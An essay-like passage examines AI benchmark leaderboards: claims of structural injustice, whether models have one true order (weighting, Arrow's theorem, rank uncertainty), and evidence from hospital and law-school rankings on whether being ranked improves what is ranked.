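The objection also applies, less strongly, to a plain score. A percentage counts every task in a benchmark equally, so a model that helps someone pick a lock may lose as many points as one that helps someone make nerve gas. Commensuration is therefore a good reason to distrust overall rankings, but it isn't an objection to ranking alone.

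### Oppression without an oppressor

Branford and Kraft take their idea of injustice from the American political philosopher Iris Marion Young. In *Five Faces of Oppression*, a reprint of work from 1990, Young (2014) extends the word "oppression" beyond its usual sense of what a tyrant does, to cover disadvantages that some groups suffer because of the everyday habits and rules of a well-meaning society. Most of the people who keep such a system going are simply doing their jobs. Every oppressed group has a corresponding privileged group, but it need not have an oppressor.

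Young names five kinds, or "faces", of oppression: exploitation, marginalisation, powerlessness, cultural imperialism and violence. Branford and Kraft argue that the first four occur in AI benchmarking.

**Exploitation** is a steady transfer of the results of one group's work to another. The clearest victims are annotators, the people who write and label test questions, often for low and unstable pay. Branford and Kraft think it happens to researchers too. A university group might publish a method that gains half a point on a popular benchmark, and a large company could then build that method into a product with millions of users.

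One objection is that benchmarks are open to anyone. Branford and Kraft reply that small laboratories can contribute improvements, but mostly only rich ones can turn them into products and market power. The same is true of much academic research. A drug company can profit from a chemist's published method, and few people would call the chemist oppressed. Branford and Kraft consider benchmarking worse because the companies that profit can also influence which scores matter. For instance, OpenAI funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath before advertising a model's results on it.

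**Marginalisation** means shutting people out of useful participation. Kraft and two colleagues had earlier examined 20 question-answering benchmarks and found that several had too many questions about men and Western places. A benchmark that is mostly about the West can discourage developers from buying training data about Asia or Africa, because the data is expensive and would do little to raise their scores. Their models then serve people there less well, while high scores make the models look accurate.

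Cost can also shut researchers out. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on the ARC-AGI puzzles. Branford and Kraft call the idea that this kind of research is inherently expensive a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the field has defined progress as whatever the expensive benchmarks measure. Their example is research on languages with little digital text, which gets little recognition because most popular benchmarks test only English and the multilingual ones are usually translations or adaptations of English tests.

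This argument is convincing about languages, but it can't explain all of the cost. Even if the field valued other things, a model that proves hard theorems would still be expensive to train.

**Powerlessness** means taking part without authority over the terms. An accountant who picks the top-ranked model usually can't check the ranking. Researchers can check it, but those who refuse to compete on the accepted benchmarks risk their careers. Branford and Kraft compare researchers to professional athletes, who are highly skilled but don't write the rules.

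Young's own account of powerlessness concerns the class divide between professionals, who use their judgement at work, and other workers, who take orders. Annotators fit this account well because they must follow their clients' instructions about which answers are right. AI researchers are professionals by any ordinary standard, and Branford and Kraft admit that applying the idea to them stretches it.

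**Cultural imperialism** occurs when a dominant group's outlook becomes the norm and other outlooks seem odd or deficient. Branford and Kraft give the example of Perspective API, which many researchers have used to score how toxic a model's writing is. Its judgements became a standard despite its known biases. Wang and colleagues say such a standard could do harm if developers train models to do well on a test for vulgar language, because the models may also avoid slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed.

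Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 110 publications and found support for the view that no benchmark is neutral. They deliberately collected works that criticise benchmarks, so the review can't show how common the faults are. But the conclusion hardly depends on how common they are, since somebody always has to choose the questions and the right answers.

Young's framework fits some of these people much better than others. She distinguishes social groups, which help make people who they are, from associations such as corporations, which people join. Speakers of a neglected language are a social group, but a small AI company is an association. Its staff may belong to oppressed groups, and it may face unfair competition, but losing to a richer rival isn't oppression in her sense.

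### Nobody's fault, but avoidable

Branford and Kraft call the injustice structural, meaning that people who each have a good reason for what they do can together keep a benchmark in place that none of them thinks is good. Conference reviewers sensibly ask for a comparison with the best models, so researchers run the popular test. Companies report the score because customers recognise it, and journalists repeat it because readers can follow it.

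Sadeghi and colleagues describe how researchers without a company's computing budget are at a disadvantage when journals and conferences expect comparisons with the latest top-ranked models. Only one of their eight interviewees raised the problem, so the study can't show how widespread it is.

Branford and Kraft think the injustice of benchmarking could be changed, and they draw on the philosopher Maeve McKeown's distinction between three kinds of structural injustice. It is *pure* if it arises from people acting acceptably. It is *avoidable* if powerful agents could end it and don't, as when rich states leave people homeless. It is *deliberate* if powerful agents keep it going for their own gain, as when corporations lobby to hold down wages in sweatshops. Branford and Kraft class benchmarking as avoidable rather than pure because, although no one set out to harm anyone, the harms are now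 well known and the leading laboratories have enough influence to change the system. They therefore give those laboratories more of the responsibility.

A single laboratory might not be able to change much. If OpenAI stopped reporting popular benchmarks, its rivals would probably keep reporting them, and customers might suspect it had something to hide. Publishers of rankings can act alone more easily, as Artificial Analysis and Arena did when they changed their scoring. If the injustice is avoidable, the publishers seem to bear more of the responsibility than the argument implies.

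As a remedy, Branford and Kraft want what the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls "well-ordered science", in which researchers choose their questions through a conversation that comes as close as possible to including every human point of view. Communities would run their own evaluations and keep the benefits. They would regularly test a system for a particular use in a particular place. Regulators would provide forums where the people affected could challenge the results, and the field would hold powerful laboratories to account for gaming evaluations.

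Anyone can vote on Arena, but Branford and Kraft cite the criticism that its voters do unpaid work for AI companies, and that they can choose between answers but can't debate what a good answer is. Branford and Kraft don't ask for a ban on rankings, and they accept that science needs some shared standards.

Having many local tests would have its own drawback. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a single dominant benchmark favours methods that suit its quirks, but when there are several, researchers can pick those on which their models do best. Developers already have many benchmarks to choose from, and most of those that Baack and colleagues counted appeared in only one developer's announcements. This makes it doubtful that a few tests control the whole field, but it fits the complaint that powerful developers choose the terms on which the public judges them.

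### Ranking, benchmarks or money

If all evaluators stopped ranking models and printed the same scores in alphabetical order, annotators would earn no more than before. The English-only tests would remain, and developers would still want to do well on them. The accountant would still be unable to check the results. The main change would be that no evaluator's weights decided the overall order and no model was officially first, so a half-point lead might bring less prestige.

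Wang and colleagues expect more from such a change. They think that many criticisms of benchmarks "are really criticisms of leaderboards". They would abolish fairness leaderboards but keep the benchmarks, grouped into suites that show several kinds of harm side by side. They think caveats are not enough because people tend to favour whatever is at the top regardless. But they also warn that chasing a single measure can do damage. For example, a developer can make a system's results more equal by making them worse for most groups, and could do so to improve an unranked score. They would still allow a specialised leaderboard for a well-understood use if it states which values it prioritises. Their position is closer to the case for measuring without ranking than to the claim that ranking is unjust in itself.

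Much of small laboratories' disadvantage comes from having less money. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that governments and universities paid for most of the early development of the internet, GPS and semiconductors, whereas AI is driven by venture capital and large technology companies, which prefer research that pays off soon. On this account, benchmarks amplify the existing inequality, because a laboratory can often raise its scores simply by using more computing power.

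Young would not accept that the problem is only money, because she argues that redistribution can't end exploitation when unchanged institutions will produce the same inequality again. A small laboratory with a large grant might well spend it competing on the same tests as everyone else. But it could also afford to build tests in its own language, so money would solve more of this problem than her argument suggests.

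### Small laboratories without a leaderboard

Public rankings have sometimes helped outsiders. Lotfi and colleagues recount that in the late 1990s and early 2000s, many researchers turned away from neural networks, the technology behind today's AI models, because another method was doing better on the benchmarks of the time. In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto won ImageNet, a public contest, by a wide margin with a neural network trained on two graphics cards made for video games. Their win renewed researchers' interest in neural networks.

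A good idea can also succeed without a winning score. The 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, a way of producing realistic images, did not claim to beat existing methods. One reviewer thought the paper might not be strong enough, but the conference accepted it, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning.

Without rankings, many buyers would probably choose familiar names, which would hurt an unknown developer with a good model. Branford and Kraft would reply that they care less about visibility than about small laboratories being able to do the work those laboratories think worthwhile without the field treating it as second-rate. That is a fair aim, but some small laboratories want to compete on the usual terms, and they would lose a chance to be noticed. The chance is smaller than in 2012, because two graphics cards are no longer enough to train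 a leading model. Critics also dispute whether arenas give every developer equal access to their data.

The best remedy for neglected languages might be another ranking. A prominent leaderboard for Swahili, designed by people who speak it, would give developers a reason to improve their models' Swahili and bring attention to the researchers already working on it. Branford and Kraft themselves say that benchmarks for such languages would direct more effort toward them if the field treated the benchmarks as central. They worry that these benchmarks gain recognition only by accepting the dominant system's rules, but Swahili speakers might think the recognition is worth that compromise.

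## Whether there is one true order of models

A model has many scores, so whether there is one true order of models depends on how well those scores agree. If some models were simply better than others, any sensible evaluator would reach the same order. A ranking would then report a fact, like a list of mountains by height, and arguments over how to weight the scores would matter much less.

### One table, two orders

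CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro gives results for nine benchmarks in five domains. It is a good test case regardless of one's view of a US government body judging a Chinese model. The table below averages the benchmarks within each domain. In software engineering, for example, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 79% on one benchmark and 60% on the other, for an average of 69.5%.

| Domain | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
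|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| Software engineering | 79.5 | 69.5 | 59 |
| Natural sciences | 87.5 | 81.5 | 82 |
| Abstract puzzles | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| Mathematics | 98.3 | 93.7 | 96.3 |
| **All five, equal weights** | 83.1 | 70.7 | 63.1 |
| **Science and mathematics only** | 92.9 | 87.6 | 89.2 |

Opus's five averages have a mean of 70.7, and DeepSeek's have a mean of 63.1. An evaluator who cares only about science and mathematics would instead average 81.5 and 93.7 for Opus, and 82 and 96.3 for DeepSeek, which puts DeepSeek ahead by 89.2 to 87.6.

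No weighting of the nine benchmarks can put another model ahead of GPT-5.5, which has the highest score on eight and ties with DeepSeek at 96% on the ninth, a mathematics contest. A model that scores at least as high as another on every test is said to dominate it, and its weighted average can't be lower. This holds only for the tests in the table, and an evaluator who added price as a tenth measure might find a different leader.

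Second place does depend on the weights, but less than the reversal suggests. Opus trails DeepSeek by an average of 1.6 points in science and mathematics and leads by an average of 13.8 in the other three domains. Suppose science and mathematics together get a share $s$ of the weight, split equally, and the other three domains split the rest equally. Opus's lead is then

$$13.8(1 - s) - 1.6s,$$

which reaches zero when $s$ is about 0.90. Under equal weights $s$ is 0.40. An evaluator would have to care about almost nothing except science and mathematics to put DeepSeek second. "It depends on the weights" is true of nearly every overall ranking, and a calculation like this shows whether it matters.

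Equal weights also don't give the domains equal influence. GPT-5.5 beats DeepSeek by 20 points on average, and hacking and abstract puzzles account for 72% of that gap. Mathematics accounts for only 2%, because all three models score above 90% on it.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

An evaluator could try to avoid weights by ignoring the sizes of the scores. The evaluator would rank the models on each test, then combine the rankings as if they were ballots. The simplest way is majority voting, in which one model ranks above another if it does better on most of the tests.

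Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, show how this can fail. They used results from HELM, Stanford's benchmark suite, on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. On formal logic, three models came out in these orders:

| Measure | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Short answers | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

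GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. Each model loses to another on most of the measures, so there is no best model.

HELM avoids circles by ranking models on their win rate, which is how often each one beats another model on a task. But a win rate depends on which other models are included, even those that a buyer choosing between two models has no reason to consider. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models on history questions by a closely related method, averaging each model's places for accuracy, speed and brevity. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 came fifth. They then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, and Claude 3 Opus dropped to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5, so Claude fell a place for speed and GPT-3.5 did not.

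The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining orders can avoid every problem of this kind. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restate his theorem with tasks as the voters and models as the candidates. If there are at least three of each, no method that uses only the orders can always produce a consistent ranking and also meet all of these conditions:

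- It works for every possible combination of orders.
- If every task puts one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
- No single task dictates the overall ranking.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two, and adding a third model can't change it.

Majority voting can fail to produce a consistent ranking, and win rates break the last condition.

The theorem doesn't apply to evaluators who average scores, as Artificial Analysis does, because an average uses the sizes of the gaps between models' scores as well as the models' order on each test. But averaging assumes that ten points on one test are worth ten points on another. Zhang and Hardt point out that a ten-point gain may be much easier to make on one task than on another, so an average can give too much credit for progress on the easier task.

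The theorem also covers every possible combination of orders, but real tests often agree. Gordienko and colleagues identify several patterns of agreement that rule out circles. In one, an evaluator can line up the models, for instance from smallest to largest, so that each measure has one best point and results get steadily worse on either side. Accuracy might peak at a large model and speed at a small one, but the majority will still give a consistent order if the number of measures is odd.

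Across thousands of combinations of models and measures, majority voting gave a consistent order in 93.7% of cases, compared with 66.6% for random orders. It always did so when all three measures were of accuracy, but only 80.8% of the time when one was of accuracy and two were of efficiency. By searching, the researchers could find a circle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, in 51 of the 57 subjects. For AI rankings, then, Arrow's theorem matters mainly when a ranking mixes different kinds of quality.

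### Broader rankings are less stable

Zhang and Hardt studied how much this matters in practice, including for averages. They measured a benchmark's diversity, meaning how much the order of models differs between its tasks, on a scale from 0 (the same order on every task) to 1 (unrelated orders). They also measured how far changes that shouldn't matter could move the overall ranking.

For benchmarks that average scores, the researchers replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This lowers the scores and shrinks the gaps between models, but leaves their expected order on that task unchanged. A task with half its answers randomised counts half as much in the average, so the researchers were in effect searching for the task weights that would disturb the ranking most.

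The Open LLM Leaderboard, which combined six tasks as different as mathematics and common sense, had a diversity of 0.82. In the worst case the researchers found, 54% of pairs among its top 100 models changed order, and one model moved about 85 places. SuperGLUE, a set of eight similar language tasks, had a diversity of 0.13, and 12% of pairs changed order. Across the seven benchmarks of this type, the correlation between diversity and instability was 0.96.

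One study tested 11 benchmarks that use win rates. In more than half of them, adding weaker models to the top fifth of the ranking moved at least one leading model by at least half the length of the list.

These are worst cases, and no evaluator would choose weights to upset the ranking. The most extreme weights also nearly erased some tasks. But even when every task kept at least half its weight, a model on the Open LLM Leaderboard could move about 45 places. Adding tasks to make an index more representative will probably make the order more sensitive to the choice of weights, unless models rank similarly on the new tasks and the old ones.

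### Shuffled answers and missing votes

Ranking models on a single benchmark doesn't require weighting different tests, but the order can still depend on the benchmark's format and scoring. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, tested 11 models on more than 22 versions of MMLU. They changed the order of the answer choices, replaced the letters A to D with rare symbols, and changed how the model picks an answer, for example by scoring the text of each choice instead of its letter. None of these changes affects what a model knows, yet some models moved as many as eight places in the ranking.

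In one experiment the researchers shuffled the answer choices in three subjects, after checking by hand that every question still made sense. Five of the 11 models changed rank. Yi-6B fell from third to ninth and lost 8.3 percentage points, while Llama-2-13B-chat rose from ninth to fifth. The researchers suspect that some models had adapted to the benchmark's format during training, but they couldn't check because the training data was not public.

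The top two models kept their places, and the instability was worst among small and medium-sized models. All 11 models are now old, and today's best models may not be as sensitive to a shuffled list. Still, the experiment shows that a rank in the middle of a table may depend on formatting.

Arenas have a similar problem with votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, dropped the most influential votes, and recalculated the ratings to confirm the result. In a set of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, removing two changed the leader. The top two models were both versions of GPT-4, and the two votes recorded losses by the same version to models ranked 43rd and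 45th.

Dropping two votes at random would almost never change the top model, so the result mainly shows that the two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied. Sports rankings have the same problem. Removing just 17 games from a set of 109,892 basketball games could change the top team. MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully written questions and expert judges, was much sturdier. Changing its top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. Better questions and judges seem to help more than a larger crowd.

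The order of models also depends on the rating system. Michigan Engineering describes how researchers gave four systems part of the votes from two collections and checked how well the resulting ratings predicted the rest. They also checked whether each system's order fitted the individual contests, and how much it depended on settings the evaluator must choose. Glicko, which is used in competitive video gaming, was the most consistent, especially when some models had far more votes than others. Arena's Bradley-Terry method was accurate only when the models had similar numbers of comparisons. Otherwise, a new model could look stronger than it was. Elo ratings and a method like the one Google uses to rank web pages depended heavily on their settings.

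An overall arena ranking also combines votes from people who want different things. When Moondra and colleagues ranked models separately by language and task, the predicted chances of one model beating another moved much closer to 0 or 1 than when they split the votes at random or by time of day. For example, a model could win 70% of votes on Japanese technical questions and 30% on Portuguese creative writing, but its overall rank might make it look average at both.

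### How uncertain a rank is

Evaluators often print margins of error beside scores, and readers often assume that two models are tied if their ranges overlap. That rule is wrong. CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro an overall score of 800, give or take 28, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini a score of 749, give or take 46. The ranges run from 772 to 828 and from 703 to 795, so they overlap. But for the true order to be the reverse, the errors have to add up in just the wrong way, and chance errors often partly cancel. If the errors are independent, the margin for the difference is

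$$\sqrt{28^2 + 46^2} \approx 54.$$

The difference is 51, with a plausible range of −3 to 105. Because that range just includes zero, the evaluation doesn't quite settle which model is better. If the difference had been 60, the two models' ranges would still have overlapped, but DeepSeek would have been clearly ahead.

A model's rank has its own margin of error, separate from the margin for its score. To estimate it, a statistician can have a computer draw a plausible score for each model from within its uncertainty, rank the models by those scores, and repeat this thousands of times. A model's 95% rank interval is the range that covers the middle 95% of its places. With CAISI's figures, GPT-5.5 comes first and Opus second in practically every draw. DeepSeek comes third in about 97% of draws and GPT-5.4 mini in the other 3%, so both have a 95% interval of third to fourth place. The statisticians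 Harvey Goldstein and David Spiegelhalter argued for rank intervals in 1996, when governments were publishing league tables of schools and hospitals.

Arena's rank spread takes a shortcut by counting two models as possibly tied whenever their ranges overlap. If each model has a margin of 8 points, the ranges overlap until the gap reaches 16, though a gap of 12 would be enough to separate them. This caution is somewhat useful when there are many models. Twenty models make 190 pairs, and if all 20 were equally good, testing each pair at the usual 5% level would produce nine or ten false differences.

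Newer methods, such as one by the economist Magne Mogstad and colleagues, allow for this by widening the margins of error until they cover all the comparisons at once. A model's best possible place is then one more than the number of models clearly above it, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number clearly below it.

First place is usually more certain than the full order. When Gordienko and colleagues repeatedly redrew the MMLU questions at random, the original winner beat every other model in 87.1% of the samples, but the full order stayed the same in only 75.6%. They tested sets of only three to five models, and a table of 20 has far more neighbouring pairs that could swap.

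All these intervals account only for chance variation in which questions or votes the evaluator collected. They don't include the effect of shuffling the answers or choosing different benchmarks.

### The evidence for a common order

The best evidence that rankings reflect something real comes from Moritz Hardt and his co-authors, and it includes some of the work on instability. Hardt's claim that the order of models carries over from one dataset to another rests largely on tests of ImageNet, the photograph benchmark. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) compared models' results on the original images with their results on a newly collected set. On one version of the new set, the top 13 models each scored between half a point and one point lower, but none moved more than one place in the ranking.

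In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately very different, then trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch. The designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet. If researchers had merely fitted their designs to the quirks of ImageNet's pictures, a better score there should not have predicted a better score on ImageNot.

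This is strong evidence for a common order, but a coarse one. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, the ImageNot comparison included six designs, each an important advance in its time. Such models are easier to rank consistently than 20 rivals released in the same year. In the 2019 comparison, the top two models, which both scored 96.2% on the original images, swapped places, and nine of the 13 models moved by one place.

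Rankings of language models agree less from test to test, and Hardt and his colleagues attribute much of this to unequal preparation. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that one family of models may look better than another only because its developers trained it more on tasks like those in the test. To remove this advantage, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) gave every model the same extra training for each benchmark before testing it in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*.

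*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* compared rankings of 61 models on 24 benchmarks before and after the models received equal preparation, according to a summary by Paper Notes. The average agreement between two benchmarks' rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76, on a scale where 1 means identical orders and −1 means opposite ones. This means that, on average, two benchmarks ranked roughly 24% of model pairs in opposite orders before equal preparation and roughly 12% after it.

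Zhang and colleagues also found that the table of scores became "essentially rank one". This is a term from algebra, and it means that one number for each model and one for each benchmark are almost enough to reconstruct every score:

$$\text{score}_{ij} \approx a_i \times b_j.$$

If $a_i$ is a model's general ability, sorting models by $a_i$ gives something close to a true order. This result is hard to explain if rankings are only a product of the evaluator's choices.

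This order reflects models' potential, but most buyers use a model as it comes. Zhang and colleagues accept that ordinary testing remains useful for judging a model that is ready for use. An evaluator also can't normally retrain a closed model such as GPT-5.5 on equal terms with an open one. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a way to prepare models without training data that brought the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks much closer together, but the evaluator still has to be able to adjust the model.

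General ability is also only part of what people mean by "best". These experiments don't suggest that the most able model is also the cheapest or the most careful, and Gordienko and colleagues found much less agreement when they added speed and length to accuracy.

### What a stable order measures

A stable order of models can still come from a test with low construct validity, which *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) defines as the extent to which a test measures what it claims to measure. The paper separates performance on a test from the capability behind it. If a model solved 80% of a set of mazes, that figure describes its performance. Describing its capability would require stating, for instance, how large a maze it can reliably solve.

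Burden says that two models that both score 99% may differ a great deal if the test is too easy to separate them. CAISI's mathematics results are close to this case. DeepSeek can overtake Opus mainly because of its lead in mathematics, which comes from three contests on which both models scored at least 92%.

A stable order of models doesn't prove that their scores measure what they seem to. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* cites an estimate that about 20% of ImageNet's images have more than one plausible label. In the ImageNet contest, a model made five guesses per image and got credit if one matched the official label. A model shown a dog sitting in a street could therefore guess two breeds of schnauzer, a terrier, a mailbox and a street sign, all of them plausible, and get no credit. The order of models stayed stable despite this problem with the labels.

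Many language model benchmarks are poor measures of the qualities they are meant to test. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Many of these were meant to measure broad qualities, such as reasoning or safety, whose definitions are disputed. Only about 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. A table headed "reasoning" may therefore rank models accurately by their scores on one set of puzzles but be a poor guide to how well they reason.

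Overall scores also assume that a single number describes each model's ability well. The method behind CAISI's overall score gives each model one number, so it would produce an order even if the models had several unrelated abilities. The evaluator has to test that assumption separately.

### Claims that hold up

The safest claim is dominance, meaning that one model does at least as well as another on every test and better on at least one, because it doesn't depend on how the tests are weighted. GPT-5.5 did at least as well as Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on every test CAISI ran, so anyone who thinks those tests matter should rank it above both. A ranking on one well-defined task is also defensible if the evaluator reports the uncertainty and the order stays the same when the format changes.

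Evaluators can sometimes sort models into broad tiers even when they can't put them in a complete order. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) notes that benchmark organisers usually aim for one complete order despite Arrow's theorem, but they don't have to. Gordienko and colleagues suggest reporting the majority order if it is consistent. If it isn't, they suggest checking whether one model still beats every other and, if none does, publishing a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. They tested this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning results. Forty gave a complete order, 21 more gave a clear winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist smaller than the full list of models.

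The claim that fails most often is that each model in a long league table is better than the one just below it. CAISI's evaluation supports putting GPT-5.5 first. It also supports putting Opus 4.6 second, except for people who care almost exclusively about science and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini should share third place.

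## Whether being ranked improves what is ranked

Even a rough ranking might be worth publishing if it made developers improve their models. Researchers have tested that idea on hospitals and universities for much longer than on AI. They often start from reactivity, which Espeland and Sauder (2007) describe in *Rankings and Reactivity* as people changing their behaviour because someone is evaluating, observing or measuring them.

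Suppose a city ranks its schools by their pupils' reading scores. A school might respond by teaching reading better. It might instead drill pupils on the kind of question used in the test, so that they score higher but read no better. Or it might raise its average by discouraging weak readers from enrolling. Each of these moves the school up the ranking, and a parent who sees only the ranking can't tell which one happened.

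### Death rates for heart surgeons

The longest-running example is New York State, which began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990. In this operation, a surgeon routes blood around a blocked artery. New York added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing both kinds of rates that November.

A raw death rate would punish surgeons who take the sickest patients, so New York adjusts for risk. It records about 40 conditions, such as diabetes and kidney failure, and uses them to predict each patient's chance of dying. Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004), in *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, calculate the adjusted rate as

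$$\text{adjusted rate} = \frac{\text{actual deaths}}{\text{predicted deaths}} \times \text{state average}.$$

The adjustment only covers what the database records. Suppose a surgeon has operated on 100 patients, with three deaths predicted and three actual deaths. Five frail patients now need surgery. Based on their records, the predicted risk of death is 10% each, but she can see that the real risk is nearer 20%. If she operates on all five, she should expect one more death, but the formula adds only half a death to her predicted total. Her ratio of actual to predicted deaths would go from 3/3 to 4/3.5, so she would look 14% worse than average even though her skill hasn't changed.

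*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives two further reasons for surgeons to avoid sick patients. A weak surgeon who takes only healthy patients is hard to tell from a good one, because nearly all healthy patients survive. A few unlucky deaths can also ruin a surgeon's reputation, while a few lucky survivals help it much less.

Surgeons admit to thinking this way. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a survey that asked New York heart surgeons about two equally risky patients, one who needed a bypass and one with a torn aorta. The state published results for bypasses but not for torn aortas, and 66% of the surgeons said they would be less likely to operate on the bypass patient.

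To find out whether surgeons acted on this, Dranove and colleagues compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania between 1987 and 1994 with changes in other states. They used records of elderly bypass patients and about 1.77 million elderly heart attack patients. Tracking heart attack patients was useful because surgeons' choices about whom to operate on don't affect who has a heart attack.

Bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania became about 4–5% less ill relative to those in the other states, judging by how much hospital care they had needed in the previous year, while heart attack patients as a whole did not. The chance of getting a bypass within a year of a heart attack rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of 13.1%, but all of the extra operations went to healthier patients.

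The sicker patients, those hospitalized in the year before their heart attack, did worse. Their heart failure readmission rate rose by roughly two percentage points, on a base of 9.4%, and they had more repeat heart attacks. Their death rate rose by 0.8 points under one assumption about when the policy took effect, but did not clearly change under another. Hospital spending per heart attack patient rose by about 4%.

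The one real benefit of publishing the death rates was that more of the severely ill patients went to teaching hospitals, which are probably better at difficult cases. But Dranove and colleagues concluded that publishing them did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

Other researchers consider the same programme a success. Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998), in *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling*, found that deaths within 30 days of a bypass fell by 33% among elderly New Yorkers between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationally, even though the patients were becoming riskier. They also found no sign that hospitals were turning patients away, since the share of New Yorkers who went out of state for a bypass fell from 12.5% to 11.3%.

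The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Both found that heart attack patients in New York became more likely to get a bypass. Peterson and colleagues measured deaths only among people who had the operation, and that death rate can fall while the patients whom surgeons turned away do worse. The studies do conflict on whether bypass patients became healthier or sicker, perhaps partly because Peterson and colleagues' data stop in 1992, the year New York began naming surgeons. New York might also have improved without publishing anything. Cutler and colleagues cite a study that found no significant difference between New York's fall in deaths from 1990 to 1992 and the fall in Massachusetts, which had no public reporting programme.

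Cutler and colleagues compared hospitals within New York from 1991 to 1999, rather than comparing states. The state flags hospitals whose death rates are significantly above or below average. In the year after its first flag for a high death rate, a hospital lost about five bypass patients a month, out of roughly 50, and nearly all of them were lower-risk patients. Its adjusted death rate fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 3.8% before the flag. Some of that fall was probably luck, because the state is most likely to flag a hospital after an unusually bad spell, and the next spell is usually closer to normal. Hospitals flagged for low death rates didn't clearly gain patients, and their death rates didn't fall.

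This is decent evidence for naming hospitals that do clearly worse than the rest. It is much weaker evidence for ranking, because Cutler and colleagues studied the flags, not differences in rank such as ninth versus twelfth place.

### Patients who don't look

Patient choice seems to play only a small part in how rankings improve hospitals, although defenders of rankings usually assume that customers will abandon a badly ranked product and so force its maker to improve it. Commonwealth Fund's *Patients May Be Making Fatal Mistake Ignoring Bypass Ratings* reports a study of 31 New York hospitals from 1989 to 2002. One of its researchers, Ashish Jha, said patients could cut their risk dramatically by choosing a top performer, but he saw "no real evidence" that they used the ratings. Surgeons with poor results were more likely to change profession, however, so the ratings may have improved care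 partly by removing the worst of them.

Reviews of the wider research show a similar pattern. SUPPORT Summaries (2016), summarizing one review, reports that three studies found hospitals with better results gained market share faster, while six found no link. But nine studies found that publishing results led hospitals to work on quality, and only two found that it made little difference. Seven studies found an improvement in patients' health, and four found none.

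Prang, Maritz and colleagues (2021), in *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals' performance*, reviewed 45 studies and called the evidence that publication improves care "moderate", meaning that more than half of the studies found a significant benefit, however large or small. The results vary widely. After England introduced star ratings for hospitals, the number of patients waiting between nine and 12 months fell by 67%. In an American trial, 6.8% of pregnant women who were given information about hospitals' caesarean rates chose a hospital with a low rate, compared with 7.0% of those who weren't.

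If AI developers are like hospitals, a ranking could influence them even if few customers read it, because staff and managers don't want to look bad. It would probably have the most influence on developers near the bottom.

### Law schools and the formula

A death rate at least measures something patients care about. The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* ranks American law schools with a formula that combines several measures, including students' test scores and grades. Nearly every school analyzes the formula to find the measures it can control, and many set targets for the scores and grades of the students they admit.

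Suppose a school ranking uses the median test score, and a school with 201 students wants a median of 165. It needs 101 students who score 165 or more, and the other 100 scores don't affect the median. An applicant who scored 164 and spent ten years as a nurse therefore does no more for the school's rank than one who scored 140. An admissions officer who cares about rank has a reason to prefer a less interesting applicant who scored 165.

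Espeland and Sauder also describe rankings as self-fulfilling prophecies. *U.S. News* asks academics and lawyers to rate schools' reputations, and those who know little about most schools may rely on last year's ranking. Good students and donors also follow the ranking, so a difference between two schools that began as chance can become real.

The law school research relies mainly on interviews with school staff, who can explain why they made their decisions but can't know what their schools would have done without a ranking. The research is convincing evidence that schools manage their numbers, but it can't establish how much they also improved their teaching.

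### Retraining a model for the test

AI developers can react to rankings faster than hospitals or law schools. A hospital may need years to train better surgeons, but a developer can retrain a model and release a new version within weeks. This could make rankings more useful in AI, since a developer can fix a fault within two months of a poor ranking.

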